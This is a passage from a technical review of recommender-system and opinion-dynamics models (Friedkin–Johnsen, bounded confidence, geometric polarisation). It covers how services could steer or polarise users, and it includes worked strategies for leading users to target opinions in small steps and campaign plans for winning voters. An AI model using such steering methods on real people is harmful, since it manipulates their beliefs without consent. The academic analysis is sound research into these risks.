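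The number of positions in the catalogue might explain why one study found polarisation and the other found a stable population. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, varied this number. They simulated 500 users of a video feed over 1,000 steps. How much of a video a user watches depends on her opinion and the video's stance, and the more she watches, the more the video shifts her opinion. The recommendation policy favours videos that the user has liked and watched before and videos that are popular with everyone, with some randomness.

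With only two video stances, at −1 and +1, users moved to the extremes, and both likes and watch time exceeded 90% of their possible maximum. With three to nine stances, one usually went viral, often the neutral one, and opinions gathered around it. With eleven or more, the service could match most users closely, and their opinions changed little. This last result holds for a policy with a fair amount of randomness. When Davidson and Ye offered 21 stances and made the policy follow past engagement more closely, an initially moderate population became more polarised and an initially polarised one became less so. In the moderate population, their measure of extreme opinions rose by 69% at one setting.

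The main simulations gave all users a susceptibility of 0.9. At that value, a user who watches half of every video settles 82% of the way from her innate opinion to the videos' stance. Davidson and Ye repeated all the simulations with a susceptibility of 0.2, at which she would settle only 11% of the way there. They saw similar patterns but much smaller effects. The model can therefore help show which catalogues push users apart, but the size of the effect depends on the susceptibility the modellers chose. Davidson and Ye also acknowledge that users in the model watch half of any neutral video, however well it suits them. This puts neutral videos at a disadvantage in the competition for watch time, which makes it more striking that they went viral so often.

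### One item for everybody

Sprenger and colleagues studied a service that must show the same item to all its users, as a television channel does. Engagement falls in proportion to the sum of the squared distances between the item and each user's opinion. They compared a myopic policy, which shows the average of the users' current opinions, with one that plans 50 steps ahead using perfect information about who influences whom and how stubborn each user is.

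In 1,000 random networks of 20 users, the planner always got slightly more engagement than the myopic policy. Compared with no recommender, both policies changed opinions by similar amounts. In the sparsest networks the average change was 0.5%, but the largest was 92.5% under the planner and 91.6% under the myopic policy. Opinions changed less in denser networks. Since planning made little difference, most of the change was a side effect of showing users the average.

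The planner had more room to improve on the myopic policy in a smaller network of six users. One is a radical with an opinion of 0 and a susceptibility of zero. The other five have opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and susceptibilities above 0.9, and none of them pays any attention to the radical. But the service counts the radical's engagement as much as anyone else's. The average of all six opinions is 0.585, so even the myopic policy begins with an item below all five moderates. That item pulls them down, which lowers the average, so the next item is lower still. The planner pulls the moderates further toward the radical, who won't move, because a single item can please everyone once their opinions are close together. In the long run, its loss was 57% smaller than the myopic policy's, and it shifted opinions by 25% more on average.

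This is steering in the full sense, even though nothing in the reward favours extreme opinions. Steering increases the reward because the service must show everyone the same item and the moderates have almost no attachment to their innate opinions. If the service could show each user a different item, it could match all six users' opinions exactly and would have no reason to move anyone. Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real service could learn enough about its users' stubbornness to plan this way.

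In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) gave each user a separate item and steered users' opinions toward the middle. Their reward is total clicks minus a penalty for opinions beyond ±0.5. The recommender's only data are the clicks, which it uses to estimate users' opinions and how each recommendation affects the whole network. It holds its recommendations constant for 60 steps at a time so that opinions can settle before the next adjustment.

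In simulations with 15 users, those with more extreme innate opinions gave those opinions more weight. The recommender got about 1.3% more engagement than a version that treated each user in isolation, and its penalty for polarisation was about 9.3% lower. Increasing the weight of the penalty reduced polarisation further without reducing engagement much. One reason is that seven of the users were most likely to click on items close to their own opinion, whether or not it was extreme. The other eight followed the click formula of Rossi and colleagues, which favours extremes. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran the policy of Rossi and colleagues on this mixed population, it produced more polarisation and fewer clicks than either the recommender or the version that treated users in isolation. That policy shows people extreme articles, which is a good way to get clicks only if people click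 as Rossi and colleagues assumed.

### When the reward is the opinion itself

A trained policy can also learn to move users to a chosen target opinion, which is a different problem from maximising engagement. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to control two outside "propagators", accounts whose opinions the recommender treats like any other user's. The users have no innate opinion and follow a version of DeGroot's rule in which the recommender connects users whose opinions are similar enough, and each user averages the opinions of their connections. The propagators' reward depends on how close the users are to the target opinion and includes a penalty for the propagators' effort.

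The trained propagators brought a group of eight users close to the target within 20 steps. The users' starting opinions on three topics came from Yelp ratings. The average deviation from the target was 0.094 when the recommender measured similarity by the distance between opinions and 0.110 when it used the angle between them. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate plans by mutation and selection, did somewhat worse, at 0.143 and 0.157, but needed less than a tenth as many iterations.

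The propagators had an easy task. In the distance version, users disconnected only if their opinions differed by more than about 80% of the largest possible distance, so nearly everyone could influence nearly everyone. If all ten accounts are connected, the two propagators hold a fifth of the weight in each user's average. If they simply repeated the target opinion, the group's distance from it would shrink by a fifth at every step, or by about 99% over 20 steps. Training may have found a more efficient or faster strategy, but DeGroot's rule already guarantees that propagators who keep repeating the target will move the group to it. Chen and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can cope with connections that form and break as opinions change. Their experiment doesn't test whether a recommender rewarded for engagement would learn to shift opinions, because the propagators were rewarded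 directly for shifting them.

An innate opinion would have limited what the propagators could do, but this limit also depends on the catalogue. In Mariano and Frasca (2026), *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, users have permanent innate opinions on several related topics, but their opinions can still grow without limit. The engagement reward is the user's opinion multiplied by the item's position, so it is largest when both are extreme. The platform subtracts penalties for polarisation, for moving users away from where they would otherwise settle, for very strong recommendations and for showing connected users very different things.

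Positions in this model have no maximum. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.5 again, a user who is repeatedly shown the same item stops 40% of the way from her innate opinion to the item. If her innate opinion is 0.4 and the item is at 10, she stops at 4.24. Now suppose the service always shows her an item three times as far from her innate opinion as she currently is. Once she has moved at all, each item multiplies her distance from her innate opinion by 0.5 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.1, so she keeps moving away without limit. If the catalogue ended at 1.0, the service would run out of stronger items and she would stop at 0.64.

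Mariano and Frasca derive a condition that rules out such runaway behaviour. In the simplest case, where the weights are the same for all users and topics, the penalties for polarisation and for moving users must add up to more than the square of the engagement weight divided by four times the penalty for strong recommendations. If the first two penalties add up to 1 and the third is also 1, the engagement weight must stay below 2. Above 2, the best policy may send opinions to infinity, or there may be no best policy. They intend the condition as a guide for designers. Real catalogues and most opinion scales have limits, so the literal prediction of endless growth is an artefact of the model.

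### What the ceiling rests on

All of these models that include an innate opinion keep it fixed for the whole simulation. This assumption limits steering more than any other, and a small change to it removes the limit. Suppose the viewer's innate opinion moves 1% of the way toward her current opinion with each film, while α stays at 0.3, β at 0.5, and the films at 1.0.

| Films watched | Her opinion if the innate one is fixed | Her opinion if the innate one drifts | Her innate opinion if it drifts |
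|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 175 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Both numbers can now settle only at 1.0. Her innate opinion still holds her back at any given moment, but it moves toward her current taste, so the service gets as far as it would under the drift rule but takes longer. If the service switches after 175 films to ones that match her current taste, she now goes back to about 0.70 instead of 0.40, where she began.

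Rossi and colleagues say that the innate opinion represents beliefs the user acquired from earlier experience or from people she trusts. If so, it is hard to see why this opinion should stop changing when the simulation begins, since a few years of recommendations are also experience. A fixed value may be a fair approximation, over the length of a study, for a political conviction held since childhood, but it seems less natural for a viewer's liking for action films, which may have begun only when she subscribed.

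These simulations usually set the innate opinion equal to the user's opinion at the first step, which creates a related problem. A researcher who starts observing the viewer at 0.4 will conclude that films at 1.0 can move her no further than 0.64. Another researcher who uses the same weights but starts observing her at 0.64 will take that as her innate opinion and put the ceiling at 0.78. At most one of them can be right, and the equation doesn't determine which starting point is correct.

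Experiments on small groups support the idea that people stay attached to their first opinion, but a short experiment can't show that the attachment is permanent. After ten films, the viewer whose innate opinion drifts is only 0.01 ahead of the one whose innate opinion is fixed.

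## Can a user who ignores distant views be led to them in small steps?

Under the drift and averaging rules, the most distant item moves the user furthest. In bounded-confidence models, an item doesn't move the user at all if it is further from her view than the confidence bound ε (epsilon). Only experiments can show whether real people ignore distant views like this, but the assumption greatly changes what a recommender can do.

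The bounded-confidence model has two standard versions. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two randomly chosen people meet at each step. If their opinions differ by less than ε, each moves toward the other by a fixed fraction of the gap, at most half. Otherwise neither moves. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (Thompsky, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this version. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone updates at once, and each person adopts the plain average of their own opinion and all others within ε of it.

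### Why opinions end up in clusters

*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with six people at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a bound of 0.2. The person at 0 hears only the neighbour at 0.2 and moves to 0.1. The person at 0.2 stays put at first because the neighbours on either side balance out. Round by round, the people at the two ends move inward. After four rounds the middle two are at 0.42 and 0.58 and can still hear each other, but each can now also hear the outermost person on their own side, who pulls them outward. In the fifth round they move to 0.38 and 0.62, too far apart to hear each other. One round later, three people are at 0.33 and three at 0.67, and nobody moves again.

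The group splits because the people who linked its two halves moved apart, even though nobody in it dislikes anyone or has an innate opinion to defend. A wider bound prevents the split. Starnini and colleagues report that a very large population with evenly spread opinions reaches consensus in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model if ε is above 0.5. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, the threshold is about 0.2 if people have very many contacts, and 0.5 if the number of contacts stays limited as the population grows.

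### Six small steps

If a recommender takes the place of the other person and never updates, the result is the drift rule with a cut-off at ε.

Suppose a viewer is at 0.2, ignores films more than ε = 0.2 from her taste, and moves halfway toward each film she accepts. The service wants her at 0.8, but she ignores films at 0.8. If it instead shows her films 0.2 ahead of her taste, each one moves her by 0.1, so films at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 bring her to 0.8. The last film has to lie beyond the target because one at 0.8 would take her only from 0.7 to 0.75. In reverse order, the same films would move her only to 0.3, because she would ignore the first five.

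Under the drift rule with the same step size, the service doesn't need such a sequence. Two films at 1.0 move the viewer first to 0.6 and then to 0.8.

Whether the service has to plan ahead depends on its reward. If the reward rises as she gets closer to 0.8, a myopic policy is enough, because the film 0.2 ahead always brings her closest that evening. With the watch-time formula from the streaming example, a myopic policy would keep her at 0.2, where a matching film earns 72 minutes and a film at 0.4 earns only 58. A long-horizon policy would move her to 0.8. The six steps earn 418 minutes instead of 432, but from the seventh evening a matching film earns 108. The loss is only 14 minutes because every film along the way is close to her taste.

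She also stays at 0.8 when the service goes back to films that match her taste, because this model has no innate opinion to pull her back. Her old favourites at 0.2 are now 0.6 away and no longer affect her, so only another series of small steps could return her to them.

Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram (2025), in *What is the optimal way to lie?*, found a similar strategy in a model where people also influence each other. One member of the group is a liar who wants everyone to reach a chosen opinion and can show each person a different false opinion. If people listen to distant opinions as much as to near ones, the liar generally does best to pretend to hold the most extreme opinion on the far side of the target, then switch to the target once people are close to it. With a confidence bound, the liar has to "hug the radius of interaction", showing each person an opinion just close enough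 for them to listen.

Some models of manipulation don't let people ignore the manipulator. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews several approaches, including one in which an outside party adds a push directly to each person's opinion. The paper proves that this party can bring everyone to any target. In a simulation, the party gathers 100 people with a bound of 0.2 at a single point. The bound limits only how these people respond to one another, not how they respond to the push, so the result doesn't apply to a recommender whose items people can reject.

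### The campaign problem

A recommender that shows everyone the same item has a much harder task, because in the Hegselmann–Krause model each person averages the item with many opinions. If n people already agree, an item placed ε ahead moves them all by ε/(n + 1). With a bound of ε = 0.2, an item moves a single viewer by 0.1 but a group of eleven by only 0.017, so the group would need 36 items to get from 0.2 to 0.8. If the people don't agree, each item also changes who listens to whom.

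Hegselmann and his colleagues call their version of this the campaign problem. Eleven voters start at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each round, a campaigner announces any opinion from 0 to 1, and each voter moves to the average of all opinions within a bound of 0.15 of their own, including the campaigner's. Three parties stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and voters choose the nearest. The campaigner works for the middle party, so the goal is to have as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 after a set number of rounds, up to ten. Three voters start in that range.

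The researchers had picked these numbers because they looked simple, and expected to solve the problem quickly. With DeGroot averaging, optimisation software solved it in seconds. With bounded confidence, they proved that a campaigner can win at most six voters in five or six rounds. For seven, eight and nine rounds, they found ways to win eight but could not rule out winning all eleven. In ten rounds, a campaigner can win all eleven.

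The problem is hard partly because tiny changes can decide whether a voter listens. An early computer search produced a plan that seemed to win ten voters, but when Hegselmann and colleagues recalculated it with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, it won four. Good plans are also rare and don't resemble one another. A genetic algorithm never won more than nine voters in ten rounds.

The campaigner also can't build a long plan by extending a short one. When the software replanned after every move, it won six voters in ten rounds by looking three rounds ahead, and eight by looking four or five rounds ahead. The campaigner can even win fewer voters with more time. In one test with random starting opinions, the best plan the software found won five voters in two rounds but only three in three rounds, because voters kept influencing each other and the campaigner couldn't stop their opinions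 from shifting.

In the early rounds of all the good plans, the campaigner's opinion lies exactly ε from some chosen voter, which pulls that voter as far as possible. The researchers therefore tried a simple method that allows only twelve moves per round: pull one of the eleven voters toward the centre at full strength, or announce the centre itself. This method found a plan that wins all eleven voters in ten rounds. With the voters numbered from 1 at the bottom to 11 at the top, the plan pulls voter 3, announces the centre twice, pulls voters 10, 6, 9, 3, 4 and 7, and then announces the centre again. The researchers saw no pattern in this order.

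Sometimes pulling with slightly less than full strength worked better. Over four rounds, the method won five voters with full-strength pulls and six when the campaigner stayed a millionth inside the bound. The first move shows how this small change can matter. To pull the voter at 0.2 at full strength, the campaigner announces 0.35. The voter at 0.5, who is already in the right place, is also exactly 0.15 away and so listens to 0.35, but wouldn't listen to 0.349999.

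Long-range planning therefore helps a great deal in this model, unlike in Sprenger and colleagues' random networks, where the planner gained little over the myopic policy. But the problem is hard because the voters share one item and also influence each other. A service that chooses films separately for viewers who don't talk to one another can lead each viewer simply by staying 0.2 ahead.

### When attention fades gradually

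A sudden cut-off is implausible, because a viewer who gives her full attention to a film 0.20 away would hardly ignore one 0.21 away. Many modellers therefore let an item's influence decline smoothly with distance. Estrada and colleagues find that groups of people form separate clusters with the cut-off but reach consensus when everyone has at least some influence on everyone else. By the same reasoning, a viewer who gives a little attention to every film will eventually reach 0.8 if the service shows her nothing else.

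"Eventually" can mean very different numbers of films, however. The following calculation keeps the step size of 0.5 but multiplies it by a weight that depends on the distance d between film and viewer. It counts the films needed to move her from 0.2 to at least 0.6, where a film at 0.8 would be within the old bound.

| Weight of a film at distance d | Always showing 0.8 | Best sequence of films |
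|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (the drift rule) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 / (1 + (d/0.2)²) | 11 | 8 |
| e^(−(d/0.2)²) | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 up to 0.2, then 0 (the cut-off) | never | 4 |

Both smooth curves start at 1 and decline over roughly the same range. At a distance of 0.6, a film keeps a tenth of its full weight under the first curve, and taking small steps means the service needs only three fewer films. Under the second curve, the film keeps about one eight-thousandth of its weight, so small steps are almost as necessary as with the cut-off. To find out whether a recommender needs a gradual sequence, a modeller would have to measure how people respond to items they find very distant, whose individual effects are the smallest and hardest to detect.

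### Broadcasting too far ahead

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, used a bell-shaped curve of the second kind to compare broadcasting with personal recommendations. Opinions in their model lie between −1 and 1, and the recommender wants everyone at 1. Each person's next opinion is

a × (average opinion of contacts) + (1 − a) × item × e^(−α(item − opinion)²)

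The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the social network. α (alpha) sets how quickly people's interest falls as items get farther from their views, so a high α means people accept only a narrow range of items.

When the recommender keeps broadcasting the same item to everyone, full agreement with that item is always a possible resting point. If α is above 2, a second stable consensus, further from the item, can appear once the item's value passes a threshold. With α = 4, the threshold is about 0.78. Broadcasting 0.5 then brings everyone to 0.5, wherever they start. If the item is at 0.9, a group that already agrees on an opinion moves to a stable consensus at about 0.05 if that opinion is below roughly 0.55, and to 0.9 if it is above. Broadcasting 0.9 can therefore leave people much further from 0.9 than broadcasting 0.5 would. In a simulated network of 20 people, broadcasting 0.9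 also led to different outcomes depending on the starting opinions.

The low consensus depends on how the formula treats rejected items. If someone rejects an item completely, the last term becomes zero but keeps its weight of 1 − a in the average, which pulls the person toward neutral. With a = 0.5, a person at 0.5 whose contacts are also at 0.5 would drop to 0.25 after ignoring an item. In the standard bounded-confidence models, rejected items leave people's opinions unchanged.

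If the bell-shaped weight instead multiplied the distance to the item, as in the table, the only possible consensus under a constant broadcast would be the item itself, and broadcasting 0.9 would never push a united group back toward neutral. Even with the hard cut-off, though, a message close to the group's opinion can still move the group further than a distant one. For example, a group that agrees on 0 and has a bound of 0.2 ignores a broadcast at 0.9 but follows one at 0.2.

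With personal recommendations, the recommender can choose the item that raises each person's next opinion the most. For α = 4, it shows a person at 0 an item at 0.35, and a person at 0.5 an item at 0.68. From 0.875 upward, it shows the target itself. Grünter and colleagues prove that this greedy policy brings everyone to the target from any starting point, and that no other policy gets them closer in the same number of steps. Planning ahead doesn't help because raising one person's opinion never lowers anyone else's, and a person who is closer to the target than another will be at least as close as them after the next item. This guarantee doesn't hold in the campaign problem, where moving one voter can break a link that another depends on.

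The pull toward neutral affects this result too. For a person at −1, the best item is at about 0.11, which is so far away that she gives it less than 1% of its full weight. The policy starts leading her in small steps only after the formula has pulled her back toward 0.

### Different bounds, and bounds that change

A recommender may not know how wide a user's range of acceptance is. Grünter and colleagues recommend planning for the narrowest plausible range. In their simulation, a higher α meant a narrower range. The true α was 7, but the recommender knew only that it was between 3 and 10. Planning for 10 moved users to the target slowly, while planning for 3 failed because the items were too far ahead of users' views.

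The asymmetry is sharper with the hard cut-off. If the service estimates the viewer's bound at 0.15 when it is 0.2, it moves her by 0.075 with each film and needs eight films instead of six. If it estimates the bound at 0.25, it shows her films she ignores, and she never moves.

When users have different bounds, the service can move each one at a different pace. Viewers with bounds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 need 12, 6 and 4 films, respectively, to get from 0.2 to 0.8. If they all have to watch the same films, the steps must be small enough for the viewer with the narrowest bound, so everyone needs 12 films.

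A person's bound might also depend on past experience. In *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (2023), each pair of people has its own bound, which rises or falls as they interact. Across many networks and settings, the simulated populations formed fewer large clusters than with fixed bounds but took longer to settle.

In a recommender, changing bounds would favour small steps even more. Suppose that each film the viewer accepts raises her bound by a tenth of the gap between the bound and 1, and that each film she ignores lowers it by a tenth. Her view starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 after she accepts four films, at 0.4, 0.58, 0.79 and 0.98. If the service first tries three films at 0.8, she ignores them and her bound falls from 0.2 to 0.146, which makes her harder to lead.

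Thompsky and her co-authors kept the bound fixed and let the frequency of contact change. Pairs meet more often after influencing each other and less often after ignoring each other. When the bound was small, opinions settled faster in dense networks but more slowly in sparse ones. They also prove that the contact weight between two connected people eventually goes to its maximum if they end in the same cluster, and to zero if they end in different clusters. A recommender that showed more of what had worked before would behave similarly. It would give up on films at 0.8 after the user had ignored a few, even though those films would have been useful later.

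### Gaps in the catalogue

Leading a user in small steps works only if the catalogue has items close enough together. Suppose it has films at every tenth except 0.5 and 0.6. A viewer who starts at 0.2 with a bound of 0.2 can move toward 0.4 but not past it. The next film, at 0.7, is always at least 0.3 away, so no sequence of films can lead her to it. The gap wouldn't matter under the drift rule, but with a confidence bound, any gap wider than ε divides the catalogue into separate regions, and a viewer who starts in one can't leave it. In a catalogue as sparse as Rossi and colleagues' news service, with articles only at −1 and +1, a neutral reader would need a bound of at least 1 to respond to anything.

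Other people can sometimes move a user close enough to a distant view for it to influence her. If the viewer has reached 0.375 and has a friend who always stays at 0.55, two conversations under the same rule bring her to 0.51, which puts the film at 0.7 within her reach. Populations without a recommender also depend on such intermediaries. Starnini and colleagues explain that people with extreme opinions can join a moderate cluster through others whose opinions lie in between. This works when everyone moves in small steps, because the people in between stay there long enough to bring the others along. If everyone moves quickly, the middle empties and the people at the extremes have no one close enough to influence them.

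The service may also create gaps through its own recommendations. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models content creators who also change, shifting toward the opinions of the users who consume their work. When the recommender maximised users' satisfaction by showing them the content closest to their opinions, the creators gathered in clusters. A recommender that took more of each user's social network into account produced fewer clusters but somewhat lower satisfaction.

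The simulated users in Schüepp and colleagues' work follow an extended Friedkin–Johnsen model with no confidence bound, so clusters alone are not evidence that people ignore distant views. If users did have a confidence bound, they might be unable to cross the gaps between clusters of creators. A service that always showed people the closest match could then lose the intermediate content it would need to lead them anywhere else.

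## What happens if disliked content pushes users away?

In the bounded-confidence models, showing a viewer a film far from her taste does not change her taste. In other models, viewers' tastes move away from films they dislike. A badly chosen film then moves a viewer away from the taste the service is trying to steer her toward, and one film can move two viewers' tastes further apart.

### Taste as a direction

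The best-known rule of this kind comes from Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, who wrote it to describe political campaigns and advertising. A person's opinions on several topics form a vector of length 1, and so do the positions in a message. After each message, the person's vector becomes

state + η × (state · item) × item, rescaled to length 1

The positive number η (eta) sets how strongly messages affect people. The term in brackets is the inner product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Recommender researchers call it the user's *affinity* for the item. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An item with positive affinity attracts the user, one with negative affinity pushes her toward its opposite, and one with zero affinity has no effect.

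Suppose η is 0.5 and a viewer's affinity for a film is 0.2, which means that her taste is 78 degrees away from it. Her taste has one part that points along the film and another at right angles to it. Each showing multiplies the part along the film by 1.5 and leaves the other part alone, and the rescaling then shrinks both equally. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, derive a formula for her affinity after t showings:

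1/affinity² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/initial affinity² − 1)

| Showings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity if she starts at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Affinity if she starts at −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.57 | −0.72 | −0.84 | −0.92 |

Six showings turn a faint liking into a near-perfect match and a faint dislike into a near-total aversion. The first showing turns the viewer's taste by only 5.5 degrees and the fourth by 11.4, because a film she barely likes has little effect on her. Under the drift rule, by contrast, the first film moves her furthest.

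If a user's affinity for the target film is −0.2, the service has to show her other films first. With η at 0.5, a film halfway between her taste and the target turns her taste by 11.5 degrees, the most that any film can, and raises her affinity for the target to 0. A second film, 51 degrees from her new taste in the direction of the target, raises it to 0.2. Six showings of the target then bring it to 0.92. Hązła and colleagues think most real persuasion works this way, by arguing that x is good because it resembles y, which the listener already likes. The service also needed intermediate items with a confidence bound, but here showing the target too early pushes the user further away.

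Under this rule, an item and its exact opposite also have the same effect on the user, because the two minus signs cancel. A service could therefore make the viewer fonder of a film by showing her its opposite. But she would rate the opposite −0.2 instead of 0.2, so a service rewarded for ratings would have little reason to do this.

### When everyone sees the same items

Suppose a whole population receives the same stream of items, each pointing in a uniformly random direction. Hązła and colleagues prove that, for two or more topics, the angle between any two people's opinions converges to either 0 or 180 degrees with probability 1. People end up in two opposed camps, or in one camp if they began close enough together. The camps never stop moving, because each new item turns them.

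In the proof, the angle between two people's opinions behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game played until the gambler loses everything or wins everything. A random item leaves the angle unchanged on average, but individual items widen or narrow it until it reaches 0 or 180 degrees. Because the average stays the same, two people who start 60 degrees apart have a 60 in 180, or one in three, chance of ending up as opposites. If the initial opinions are spread evenly in all directions, the two camps will be about the same size.

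An advertiser can divide people without meaning to. In one of Hązła and colleagues' simulations, 500 people start with random opinions on three topics and no opinion on a new product. With η at 1, the advertiser shows everyone the same advertisement five times, linking the product to one side of the first topic. The formula gives a final opinion on the product of 0.72 for someone who began at 0.5 on that topic, and −0.72 for someone who began at −0.5. The population also becomes more polarised on the original three topics.

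Hązła and colleagues also worked out how a campaigner with unlimited messages could bring the most people to a chosen position. The campaigner finds the half of the opinion space that contains the most people, gathers them around any point in it, then moves them gradually to the target. Everyone else ends up at the opposite position. When there are many topics, finding even approximately the most crowded half may be computationally infeasible.

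In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) found that the kind of polarisation depends on the items. They call it *strong* if people approach complete agreement or opposition and stay there. They call it *weak* if, at any late enough time, people are very probably close to agreement or opposition but may later move away from that state.

Weak polarisation occurs if each item belongs to a single genre, the genres are at right angles to one another, and all are equally common. Suppose two viewers both score 0.8 for musicals, but one scores 0.6 for action films and the other −0.6. They start 74 degrees apart. With η at 0.5, each action film multiplies both viewers' action scores by 1.5 before rescaling, and each musical does the same to their scores for musicals. After ten more action films than musicals, the viewers are 177 degrees apart. After ten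 more musicals than action films, they are less than 2 degrees apart. When the numbers are equal, both viewers are back where they started.

Ties like this recur forever but become rarer, so at a random late moment the viewers would probably be almost identical or almost opposite. If one genre is even slightly more common than the other, the polarisation becomes strong. Gaitonde and colleagues also proved strong polarisation for two other rules. In the first, the size of the push doesn't depend on how much a person likes or dislikes the item. In the second, people react to each issue by moving toward those on their own side and away from those on the opposite side.

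### When each user sees different items

A recommender can avoid this split by choosing items separately for each user. Dean and Morgenstern studied a service whose reward is the user's affinity for whatever it shows her. They found that the service can get nearly the maximum reward by repeatedly showing her any item she likes, even if she likes it only slightly at first.

They measure performance by *regret*, the total shortfall from a perfect score of 1 across all steps. For the viewer whose affinity starts at 0.2, the shortfalls are 0.8, 0.71, 0.58 and so on. They add up to about 3.1, however long the service keeps showing her the film. For a film with an initial affinity of 0.8, the total would be about 0.4. Over 1,000 showings, the first film's average score is 0.997 and the second's is 0.9996. If her taste were fixed, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.8.

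The service therefore has little reason to find out what she really likes. It only needs to know whether she likes a film at all, and Dean and Morgenstern give a simple test that works even if ratings contain random errors. The service takes two films that point in sufficiently different directions, one of which she likes. It shows her one of them repeatedly and adds up her ratings. If the total is positive, it keeps showing her that film forever, and otherwise it switches to the other. The length of the test and the regret grow only logarithmically with the total number of showings. If she dislikes the test film, seeing it pushes her away from it but never makes her dislike the other one.

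A myopic policy that always shows the closest film already has constant total regret, so planning ahead could gain the service at most that small amount.

If the service gives every user the item closest to her tastes, Dean and Morgenstern expect what they call *mode collapse*, in which users near an item all converge on it. With eight films spaced evenly around a circle, a population with tastes in every direction would collapse onto eight points, though no one would move more than 22.5 degrees. If everyone saw the same random stream of items instead, the same population would end up at two opposite points.

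Repulsion plays no part in mode collapse, because the service shows people only films they like. The drift rule would also move each user to her closest film. A simulation that combines the geometric rule with a good personalised recommender may therefore show very little about what happens when disliked content pushes users away.

The outcome can change if creators adapt too. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) modelled a service in which recommendations change users' preferences while creators alter their content to attract users. They proved that such a system is guaranteed to polarise. Common methods of promoting diversity failed to prevent this, but limiting recommendations to the most relevant items could preserve variety. Showing people only what suits them best has the opposite effect in Dean and Morgenstern's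 model, where the catalogue is fixed.

### Keeping a taste where it is

Dean and Morgenstern also considered a service whose goal is to keep its users' tastes unchanged. Its reward is the affinity between the user's current taste and her original one. If an item in the catalogue matched her original taste exactly, the service could repeat it. If the closest item is an imperfect match, repeating it isn't good enough, because her taste moves to that item and the service then loses about the same amount of reward at every step.

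Their solution is to choose items at random, with probabilities that make the sideways pulls cancel out. Suppose the two closest films each lie 30 degrees from the viewer's taste, one on either side, and the service shows each half the time. On average, a film then stretches her taste by 0.75η along its original direction and by only 0.25η sideways. Rescaling gradually removes any sideways part, so her taste keeps returning to where it began. Her affinity for each film stays at about 0.87, which is 0.13 less per showing than the perfect match the service could have created by repeating one film.

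The method fails if the films are too far apart, because a balanced mix of them would then polarise her. If they lie 60 degrees to either side of her original taste, the average stretch is 0.25η along that taste and 0.75η at right angles to it. A few chance repeats of one film turn her toward it, and once she has turned by more than 30 degrees, she dislikes the other film. After that, every showing of either film pushes her further in the same direction.

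In general, the service has to find probabilities that make her original taste the dominant eigenvector of the average of each item vector multiplied by its own transpose, which is the direction that this average matrix stretches most. Dean and Morgenstern show that standard optimisation software can check whether such probabilities exist for a given catalogue. They also prove that the method's regret grows only logarithmically if the items the service uses don't conflict with one another and people become less sensitive to recommendations over time. If her sensitivity stayed constant, her taste would never settle, although it could stay close to the original if each film had only a small effect.

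The service also has to know her original taste, but each film it shows her to learn this changes her current taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that ratings are enough to distinguish her original taste, at least from similar ones, if the films cover every dimension and the ratings are free of error. They leave a practical method for estimating her original taste to future work.

### Bias without repulsion

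Hązła and colleagues call their rule a form of *biased assimilation*, a psychology term for judging evidence by whether it agrees with one's existing view. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and his colleagues gave people with opposing views the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides became more extreme. Each side can become more extreme by giving extra weight to the half of the evidence it likes, so this result doesn't require repulsion.

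Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, built a model of this reweighting. A person's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and the sources around her have an average opinion s. She multiplies their support for 1 by x^b and their support for 0 by (1 − x)^b, where b is the strength of her bias. If w is the weight on her own opinion, her next opinion is

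(w·x + x^b·s) / (w + x^b·s + (1 − x)^b·(1 − s))

With b = 0, this is DeGroot's average. When b is below 1, everyone settles at the same intermediate opinion. When b is above 1, people who start above a threshold eventually move to 1, and those who start below it eventually move to 0. For example, if b is 2 and the sources lean slightly toward 1, with s = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4. With w = 1, someone at 0.5 moves to 0.52 and eventually to 1, while someone at 0.3 moves to 0.28 and eventually to 0.

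The two senses of "biased assimilation" give opposite predictions for one-sided content. In the geometric model, a message from the other side pushes people away. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, someone who sees only articles at 1 has no evidence for 0 to favour, so she moves toward 1, slowly at first. With b = 2 and w = 1, a reader at 0.1 moves to 0.11 after one article and passes 0.5 after twelve. A recommender could move her to the target without showing intermediate items. Results for "biased assimilation" are therefore comparable only between studies that use the term in the same sense.

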